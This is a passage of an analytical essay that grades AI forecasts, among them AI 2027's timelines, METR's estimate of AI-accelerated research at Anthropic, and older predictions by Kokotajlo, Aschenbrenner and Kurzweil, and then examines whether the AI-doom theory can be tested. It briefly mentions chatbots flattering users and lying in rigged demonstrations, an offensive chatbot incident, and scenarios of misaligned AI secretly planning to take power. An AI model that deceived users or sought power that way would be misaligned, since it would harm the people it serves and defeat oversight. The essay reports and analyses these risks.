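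They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the share as about 80%, a number METR called very uncertain. The 1.7 appears to come from this share, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. If the total speed-up were 1.3, AI would account for a speed-up of only 1.24, and on the half-and-half assumption reality would be well behind the scenario. If the total were 3, AI would account for 2.6. The claim that reality is five months ahead therefore holds only if METR's central estimates are about right.

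The estimate of "about twice" could be too high for several reasons. METR acknowledges that other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. The index covers tasks that a computer can check, so it may exaggerate progress on vaguer work such as choosing a research direction. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR also lists reasons the estimate could be too low. For example, growth rates had risen further in the most recent data, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became in practice. The team did not fully agree, and "about twice" is the view of most of those who worked on the estimate.

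The result also depends on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which METR's report calls only Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 for the acceleration of its index (a different measure from the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI). METR's figure was higher because it included these newer models. Zvi accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at the Mythos model, and otherwise no change in the trend.

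Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the cuts. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too. METR agrees that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. The consultant Brinsa (2026) complains in the subtitle of *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public "got the verdict without the evidence".

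Brinsa also points to a second METR document, on a risk report that Anthropic published in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was not yet speeding up research by a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The agreement between Anthropic's private estimate and METR's is somewhat reassuring, but both rely on Anthropic's data, so an error there would affect both.

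The most dramatic-sounding evidence is the weakest. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave this very little weight because people had answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. People had overestimated such gains before. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work, but METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier overestimates.

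A reader who had fully trusted Lifland and colleagues' August model should not simply have adopted METR's estimate. The model gave odds of 4 to 96 on a speed-up of 1.7 or more. If METR's result was five times as likely with such a speed-up as without one, the odds rise to 20 to 96, a probability of 17%. The result would have to be more than 24 times as likely to raise the probability above 50%. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that the model had been wrong and began looking for the reason, which is sensible if they had never fully trusted it. METR's result surprised others too. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

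### How the authors' dates moved

The authors forecast three milestones that are easily confused in news reports. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather do research with that AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the authors' other name for AGI. All the dates below assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

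| Milestone | Forecaster | Median date, and when the forecaster held it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 (January 2026), mid-2028 (April), November 2027 (August) |
| Automated Coder | Lifland | Early 2032 (January 2026), mid-2030 (April), January 2030 (August) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo | End of 2028 (August 2026), some time in 2027 (November) |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland | About 2030 (before METR's report), some time in 2027 (November) |
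| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Kokotajlo | 2028 (February 2025), December 2030 (January 2026), about mid-2029 (April) |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland | 2031 (April 2025), start of 2035 (January 2026), about mid-2033 (April) |

In November the authors gave a 35 to 65% chance that the last of these milestones would arrive before 2028. Their dates had moved later in 2025 and earlier throughout 2026. Newspapers reported in January that Kokotajlo had pushed back his deadline, but within three months he started to move it earlier again.

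*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the reasons for the April change, so readers can judge them. It cites two pieces of evidence, the growing use of coding agents and new measurements from METR. The measurements led Kokotajlo and Lifland to shorten their estimates of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo made another change that is harder to check. He had thought that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years at an 80% success rate, but he reduced this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

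The August distributions were very wide. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by January 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070. An arrival in 2027 would not prove Lifland badly wrong, but it was far from what he expected in August. Three months later, he said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months.

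AI 2027 tries several methods for its November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher. It defines research taste as an AI's judgement about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extrapolate the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
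| Keep only the simulated futures in which the speed-up is 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gave a later date when the simulated futures were also required to have a speed-up of 1.2 in May. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the data come from Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent progress turns out to be a short burst, nearly all of the methods will be wrong.

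In a later post, Zvi said the revision was in the right direction but too large for some people. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and said it would surprise but not shock him if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reported that Paul Christiano, whose 2019 account of AI failure gave no dates, now saw a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. The new forecasts will be easier to grade than the old ones, which the authors could defend by saying that 2027 was only the mode. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher or a deliberate slowdown, the authors will have been wrong about something they called likely.

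### Measures that run out

A forecast about a benchmark can become hard to grade when AI systems get close to the maximum score. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the usual cycle, in which researchers publish a test, AI systems soon get nearly everything right, and researchers write a harder test whose scores aren't comparable. By the end of 2025, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 81%, which left less than 20 points for measuring later progress.

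OSWorld changed because its maintainers fixed bugs and released a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, after *AI 2027* had made its forecast about the original. Claude Sonnet 3.7's score rose from 28% to 36% with the revision, while the score of OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%. No single correction can convert old scores into new ones, so nobody can say exactly when the forecast of 65% came true.

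METR introduced time horizons partly to avoid this problem. Human working time gives easy and hard tasks a common scale, so a trend can continue from one set of tasks to the next. But METR still needs tasks that the best models fail, and long ones are expensive to make. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited data. At an 80% success rate, its horizon was 27 minutes. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project warned that horizons would become harder to measure as models improved.

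Even with a perfect measurement, it would have been unclear what horizon to expect if the world were on the *AI 2027* schedule. The original model implied an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, while the newer one implied about a year. A horizon of two months would therefore be far ahead of schedule on the original model and far behind on the newer one. By August, Lifland and colleagues were unsure whether any finite horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder.

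They therefore began to rely more on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and also used company revenue. The simplest version of the uplift method has three inputs. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. He assumed that the amount above 1 doubles every five months. It has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

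Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. This measure will stay usable for longer than a benchmark, but its current value is disputed. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. The same calculation gives May 2029 if the true value was 1.2 and September 2027 if it was 4. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having all its staff work four times as fast.

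Replacing a measure is often necessary, but it gives forecasters another chance to influence the result. Here the authors explained the change, and the three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, so the change doesn't seem to have moved their forecast much. It would be safer for a grader to keep scoring the original forecasts for as long as the old measures work, and to set new forecasts in advance for each replacement.

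### Speed, goals and takeover

These grades are almost entirely about how fast AI is improving or what companies were doing in 2025. The scenario places the decisive events involving misaligned goals and takeover in 2027 or later, so a grade of 2025 could not cover them.

The chapters on 2025 contain a few statements about AI behaviour. They described models that flatter users and lie in rigged demonstrations, which models already did when the authors were writing. A riskier prediction was that there would be no more public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as a Google chatbot telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The authors list this as only a possible counterexample, because their forecast excluded behaviour that users had deliberately provoked and this was partly provoked. Either way, an offensive chatbot is poor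 evidence about whether a much more capable system would secretly plan to take power.

Someone who expects AI to stay under control could have made the same forecasts about speed, so neither a pace of 0.65 nor a speed-up of 1.7 counts for or against that view. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also treats speed and danger separately. It says that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

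Speed still affects the danger indirectly, because if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 instead of 2032, researchers have five fewer years to learn how to control it. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to do so. Faster progress makes that claim more urgent, but supporting it requires separate evidence.

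## The record of other dated AI forecasts

Kokotajlo published the story *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Most of its dates have now passed, so it can be checked over a longer period than *AI 2027* can. Other people have also made dated AI forecasts, some as stories and some not, and comparing their results with his helps show how good his forecasts were.

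### Kokotajlo's 2021 story

In 2025 a reader went through the story's chapters on 2022, 2023 and 2024 and noted anything that could reasonably count as a prediction. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) reports the grades for 35 of these predictions, some of which were loose. For example, the sentence "The hype is building" became a prediction that the hype would be building in 2022. Each prediction got 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong.

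| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The post itself gives totals of 8 ambiguous and 6 wrong, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.

Getting more than half right is impressive for a story written in 2021, but the grader spent only about an hour on the scores, went mostly by intuition, and changed several after hearing from Eli Lifland, who hadn't checked them all. The grader thought one of the story's most impressive predictions was that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but originally cited as evidence a model trained with less than a tenth of that. A commenter suggested a better example, Grok-2, at about 3 × 10²⁵, and the grader switched to it.

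The grader also rated each prediction's difficulty on a scale borrowed from the research firm Arb. A 1 means the prediction was already generally known, 2 that experts agreed on it, 3 that it was speculative but on trend, 4 that it was above trend or oddly detailed, and 5 that there was no trend to go on. Multiplying correctness by difficulty gave an average of 3.37. The average for correctness alone was 1.43, although the yearly counts imply 1.34. Dividing 3.37 by 1.43 gives about 2.4, which is the average difficulty weighted by correctness. Kokotajlo's typical success was therefore a little bolder than the expert consensus of 2021. Every prediction that was plainly wrong had a difficulty of at least 3.

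For comparison, Arb gave the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for the combined score. Arb admits that the comparison is unfair to Asimov, who was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

Two of the worst misses were about 2024. Kokotajlo expected the hype to fade and chatbot growth to slow, and he expected new factories to ease the chip shortage. Seven new chip factories did open between 2022 and 2024, but only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

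When Collier went through the story with Kokotajlo in 2026, they disagreed with the earlier grader about one prediction, that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024. The grader had listed it among the three most impressive calls. Collier counted it as a miss because companies had trained some bigger models despite a shift towards efficiency, and Kokotajlo agreed. Nobody had defined "substantially" in advance.

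The two of them found some striking successes in Kokotajlo's forecasts for 2025 and 2026. He had written that companies would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run for longer in "bureaucracies", in which several AIs take notes and review each other's work. He had also predicted agents that use a computer and browse the web by themselves, and he called 2026 the year of the AI assistant. He wrongly expected companies to make the agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy. They used problems in maths, coding and web research instead.

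One successful prediction was related to misalignment. Kokotajlo expected safety researchers to set up situations in which an AI could gain from treachery, and he expected them to get confusing results and argue about them. Collier says this happened a lot in 2025. But the prediction was about what researchers would do, and people who think AI will turn out safe could have made it too.

Kokotajlo's largest miss was about politics. In his story, AI propaganda and censorship grow until, by 2026, American liberals and conservatives use separate sets of technology. He now thinks he was probably wrong, though he can't be sure how much AI propaganda there is, because the people who run bot networks don't publish their results. He also expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, but he says the number is already in the billions.

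The 2025 grader had the impression that Kokotajlo's technical predictions were more accurate than his predictions about society, and his incorrect prediction about propaganda fits that impression. The difference matters for a risk scenario such as *AI 2027*, whose later chapters depend on what governments, companies and the public do as well as on what the technology can do.

The grader also tried using a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to extract and grade the predictions. It extracted 29 predictions from the story, and the grader accepted 23, including two that the grader had missed. But the model merged separate claims and invented deadlines, turning a passage about 2024 into a prediction about 2030. It also graded a prediction about 2030 as if the outcome were known. On the claims for 2022 and 2023, its correctness scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale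 from 0 to 2. Based on the yearly counts, a program that marked every claim as right would have differed by about 0.47. The model had no web search, which explains some of its errors, and newer models would surely do better.

### Aschenbrenner's growth rates

*Situational Awareness* is easier to grade in one respect, because its near-term forecasts are mostly rates of growth. Aschenbrenner expected the computing power used to train the leading models to grow about 3.2 times a year, and better algorithms to contribute a similar gain. A year later, his spending forecast seemed roughly on track. His trend implied about $300 billion of investment in AI in 2025, and four American technology companies alone planned to invest about $320 billion that year, much of it in AI. The largest confirmed training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips, fewer than the roughly 300,000 his trend implied.

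Jamie Harris published a broader evaluation, *How did Leopold do?*, in the spring of 2026. He had Anthropic's Claude check the essay's main claims against evidence up to March, and had Google's Gemini criticise the results twice. Harris wrote the prompts and worked on the presentation, but he says the substantive analysis is Claude's.

According to the evaluation, infrastructure spending and algorithmic efficiency had exceeded Aschenbrenner's predictions. Benchmark scores had broadly met his expectations, although the leap had felt less shocking than he described. AI could use tools but could not yet take over a colleague's whole job, and governments had reacted more slowly than he expected. His forecast of AGI by 2027 was still unresolved. Harris said it had looked implausible six months earlier, but recent progress in software engineering had made it more credible.

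Revenue was one of the clearer shortfalls. Aschenbrenner had predicted that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the evaluation found $60 billion at best. One reader replied that an error of less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially since it was not yet April. Another thought Anthropic's revenue was really about $20 billion.

Events soon changed the picture. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July. If a grader may add companies together, Aschenbrenner's forecast came true almost exactly on time. If the forecast was about a single company, it was wrong, because Anthropic was at around $65 billion in September. But even then his reasoning did well. He had started from about $2 billion in February 2024 and assumed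 a doubling every six months, which means five doublings by August 2026:

$2 billion × 2⁵ = $64 billion

The gap between $64 billion and $100 billion comes from rounding up at intermediate steps, so a grader would score his forecast much higher on the growth rate than on the published figure.

Graders also disagreed about China. One commenter complained that Harris's first version had neglected the essay's central question, whether the United States and China would enter an AI arms race, and said there was no sign of one. Another mostly agreed, writing that Chinese companies had become more competitive but that there was little evidence of a big state push. Harris then added a section on China, concluding that competition had intensified as predicted and that most of the specific claims were right. These judgements are compatible, since two countries can compete harder without entering an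 arms race. But Aschenbrenner's wider argument depends on an arms race, so a grader who gives him credit for growing competition has tested a weaker claim than the one he made.

Nearly everyone counts against Leopold Aschenbrenner his forecast that openly available models would fade and secret algorithms would give America a lasting lead. Open models thrived instead, and Chinese developers made their own innovations. A reply in the discussion of *How did Leopold do?* calls this his most consequential error, because a country gains less by concentrating computing power if capable AI spreads cheaply. Another grader wondered whether "wrong" was too harsh, since some Chinese models may have learned from the outputs of American ones.

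### Forecasts without a story

Forecasters who answer a fixed list of questions can't choose only the ones that suit them. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI describes the respondents as mostly junior people in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

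| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, where 1 is an expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (basic computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
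| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The respondents predicted benchmark scores well, except on Cybench. Some had thought companies would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores because these would attract scrutiny. The respondents were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory, where they expected too little revenue and too much public concern.

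The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the starting figure was based on an OpenAI number from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8 times. Even tripling the correct total would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Averaged across the seven questions in the table, about 77% of the ranges contained it, which is close to the 80% expected. For revenue, only 58% did. But because everyone forecast the same seven results, these roughly 900 ranges are much closer to seven tests of calibration than to 900.

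People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly lower on the benchmarks than people who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The survey therefore gives little reason to trust one group's dates over the other's.

Todd compares forecasters over the following 18 months and finds that nearly all of them expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and Todd suggests that a reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Some of his figures come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which he joined in August 2025.

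| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours already in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
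| Work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | Apparently September 2026 |

The last result could take years to validate formally. If it is confirmed, the typical researcher's forecast was almost three decades too late. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance of occurring by the end of 2027.

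He gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Second, he misread benchmark scores. On a steady trend, he says, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a gain of a few points at the bottom of the scale can be a sign of a larger one later.

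Todd graded his own forecasts along with others', but he reports his worst misses, and the forecasts erred in the same direction on nearly every measure he lists. One exception is that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. He may also have been too optimistic about revenue, since his median forecast for the end of 2026 was $225 billion across the leading companies. He considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, even though the largest company in its scenario earns only $38 billion a year in September 2026, far less than Anthropic did.

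Jessica Taylor's yearly collection, *2025 in AI predictions*, grades twelve public predictions about 2025 and rates ten of them false or mostly false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human, and one forecaster expected a score of 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam, where the best result was about 37%. Dario Amodei had said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which the collection marks as false in the relevant sense. The one clearly correct prediction came from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who said that no system would manage more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of the year.

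The two records differ mainly because they include different people. Taylor calls hers a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable predictions about next year tend to expect a lot from it. Everyone on the panel was asked the same questions, including people who would never have posted a prediction in public. The records also differ because many of Taylor's predictions are about AI replacing workers or surpassing humans, while many of Todd's are about test scores.

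Forecasters have not always underestimated the speed of AI progress. A 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which Open Philanthropy (2023) cites, found weak and inconclusive evidence that the site's users expected faster progress than occurred. Readers who correct today's forecasts for the errors of 2025 and 2026 assume that the next errors will be in the same direction.

### Older predictions

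People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the field began. In 1950 Alan Turing expected machines to pass his conversation test about 30% of the time by 2000. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought that someone would probably build an "ultraintelligent" machine by the end of the twentieth century, and the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. Simon's deadline passed in 1985 and Good's in 2000, so both were wrong, but the miss counts less against Good because he had said only that such a machine was more likely than not.

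Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years from the time of the prediction. They found no support for the popular joke that forecasters always predict it will arrive just before they die.

The best-known result in Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts' predictions about AI looked just like everyone else's, was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to errors in a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction removes the study's evidence that expertise doesn't help in forecasting AI, but it doesn't show that experts are good at it.

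The rest of the record is still discouraging. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that the predicted dates differ by a century or so, so many of them must be badly wrong. Apart from the very oldest, older and newer predictions also have similar distributions, which is weak evidence that forecasters aren't learning much from events. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined several well-known cases closely and found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement.

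The public record probably makes researchers of the time look more optimistic than they were. In the 1970s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, surveyed computer scientists, and most of them correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. But in Armstrong and Sotala's data, the whole survey seems to be counted as a single prediction, with the same weight as one enthusiast's forecast.

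The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts have been graded more thoroughly than anyone else's from this period. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009. Stuart Armstrong split the description into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to judge them, giving each volunteer the statements in a different random order. Volunteers on the website Youtopia graded the statements separately. *Assessing Kurzweil* compares both sets of grades with Kurzweil's own.

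| Who graded | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, in one count | 102 of 108 (94%) | – |
| Kurzweil, in another count | 127 of 147 (86%) | – |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 57% |

Kurzweil added that some of the predictions he had marked as wrong were not wrong, so the table gives only the share he marked as correct. The two groups of volunteers, who had no reputation at stake, differed by 12 percentage points, but both found that Kurzweil had greatly overrated his accuracy. Armstrong still considered the result acceptable for forecasts made ten years ahead.

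Some of the gap comes from differences in how people interpret the predictions. Readers noticed that Kurzweil seemed to call a technology "common" once anyone could buy it, and that he counted a processor with several cores as several computers. The counts of 108, 147 and 172 statements also come from dividing his predictions in different ways. If the first of four claims is false and the other three depend on it, one grader records one miss and another records four.

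Kurzweil's defenders have said that his predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If so, the progress he expected in ten years took 20, a pace of 0.5 in the terms that the AI Futures Project uses. But *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) notes that many of his predictions are "once true, always true". People rarely give up portable computers or speech recognition once they have them, so his score should keep rising as long as technology advances. If his predictions had no dates, most of them would eventually come true, as would those of anyone else who had guessed which technologies people would want.

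### How far to trust a good record

Readers in 2026 know about *What 2026 looks like* largely because so much of it came true. People must have written many other stories about AI in the 2020s, and hardly anyone goes back to grade the ones that failed. Suppose 20 people each wrote one, and each had a 5% chance of looking impressive by luck alone. The chance that at least one of them would is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

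Kokotajlo's success was probably not mainly luck, because he got several separate developments roughly right, including chatbots, models that reason at length, and agents. But a reader who found the story through its reputation should give that success somewhat less weight. This problem affects *AI 2027* much less, because it was widely read from the start and people began grading it within months, before they could know whether it would do well.

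Collier asked Kokotajlo how much his record should make her trust *AI 2027*, and he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He said the newer scenario is easier in that it covers fewer years, but that it involves more technological changes, including new AI architectures and an intelligence explosion. His success in 2021 is evidence that he can work out the next few steps from existing technology, but *AI 2027* depends on his doing the same from systems that nobody has built.

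Hit rates also depend on how many easy claims a forecaster includes. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, which gives a hit rate of 50% even though the only interesting part was wrong. Difficulty ratings like those for Kokotajlo's story partly correct for this, but the grader assigned them in 2025, when chatbots that pay for their own training no longer seemed strange, and it is hard to remember how surprising such a prediction used to be.

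The 35 claims from Kokotajlo's story also provide less evidence than 35 independent claims would, because several of them depend on the same judgement that language models would keep improving and people would pay for them.

Most of these records lack a baseline, meaning the score someone would have got by using a simple rule or repeating what informed people already believed. One of Armstrong's readers remembered marking which predictions he agreed with in Kurzweil's book when he was a high-school student. Those notes, if he ever found them, would have made a better comparison than chance, because they would show how Kurzweil did against an interested amateur at the time. Kokotajlo's story has no such baseline, as nobody has graded other forecasts from 2021 on the same scale.

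The same forecasting skill can look large or small depending on the baseline. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results. But the simple model, which used each team's record and home advantage, was itself only 0.8 percentage points better than one that used home advantage alone, and the market added another 0.4. The market's gain was therefore half as large as the gain from including the teams' records.

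The obvious baseline for AI is to continue the trend, but a forecaster has to decide where the trend starts. On FrontierMath, for example, the best score near the end of 2024 was 2% until OpenAI reported about 24% for its new model, o3. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%. Because scores can't rise above 100%, it makes sense to use odds (the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved) and assume they grow by the same factor each year.

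| Starting point at the end of 2024 | Growth in the odds during 2025 | Score this implies for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, before o3 | 34 times | 96% |
| 24%, after o3 | 2.2 times | 60% |

The actual score was 94% by September 2026. A forecast of 90% would have been far more accurate than the 60% baseline but slightly less accurate than the 96% baseline, even though the starting points of the two baselines are only a few weeks apart.

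## The charge that undated accounts of AI catastrophe cannot be tested

Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and Kurzweil all said what would happen by when, so graders can argue about how well they did. Yudkowsky and Soares gave no dates in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so nobody can grade the book in that way. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published two months after the book, Barnett and colleagues make the broader complaint that existing AI systems can't be used to test the book's theory either.

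According to the theory, companies can train an AI to behave well but can't choose the preferences that the training produces. In ordinary conditions those preferences lead to helpful behaviour. An AI powerful enough to get its way would pursue them further, and everyone would die as a side effect. The case against this theory can be set out as three premises:

1. The theory makes distinctive predictions only about future superintelligence, and none about the systems that come before it.
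2. When new evidence has seemed to contradict the theory, Yudkowsky and Soares have said afterwards that the two were compatible all along.
3. A theory of this kind deserves little credence.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work in the economy. When a reader posted their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter said their business made it hard to read the essay in good faith. Another replied that Yudkowsky's institute pays him $600,000 a year and might lose its donors if he announced that the risk was low. Barnett wrote that he had been publicly sceptical about AI risk since at least 2023, before he planned to start an AI company, and that he didn't think money had much influence on Yudkowsky's views either. Both sides have something to gain from being believed, so their motives don't help a reader choose between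 them.

### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares give a general answer to the first premise in *Resources for Part II*, where they write that an outcome can be more predictable than the pathway "because many paths lead to the same destination". Their example in the book is a game against the chess engine Stockfish, in which spectators can predict that a human player will lose but can't foresee the moves.

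Radioactive decay is an even clearer example. If an atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say in which minute it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. So someone may be right to feel certain that an event will happen even if they can't predict when.

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* also gives good evidence that the timing of AI progress is hard to predict. Forecasters on Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049 when asked in 2021, in 2037 when asked a year later, and in 2033 a year after that. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AIs did so that July. But the difficulty of predicting the date doesn't show that the outcome is easy to predict.

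People trust predictions about Stockfish and radioactive atoms because of past observations. Physicists have watched enormous numbers of identical atoms decay. Chess players have ratings that summarise their earlier results, and the gap D between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected share of the points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In the Elo rating system, a gap of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 91%, and a gap of 800 gives 99%. Nobody can calculate such a figure for humanity against a superintelligence, because there are no past results between them.

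The chess comparison also assumes a conflict between people and the AI. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* points out that to predict that the chess champion Garry Kasparov will win, you have to know that he is trying to win, as well as how he might choose each move. Stockfish's programmers built it to win, but the two sides disagree about whether a superintelligence would have goals that conflict with human survival. The comparison supports the claim that people would lose such a conflict but provides no evidence that it would occur.

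Szilard's warning about nuclear weapons, another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, rested on more evidence. Early in 1939 he and the physicist Walter Zinn tested whether uranium releases neutrons when it splits, as a chain reaction requires, and found that it does. If they had found none, Szilard would have had little reason to warn anyone. He couldn't say when a bomb would be ready, but he had already put the idea behind his warning to a test it could have failed. Similarly, climate scientists can't forecast the weather on a given day in 2100, but the models they use to estimate that decade's average temperature also give estimates for 2040. Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares want them to name an earlier result that their theory predicts and a rival theory doesn't.

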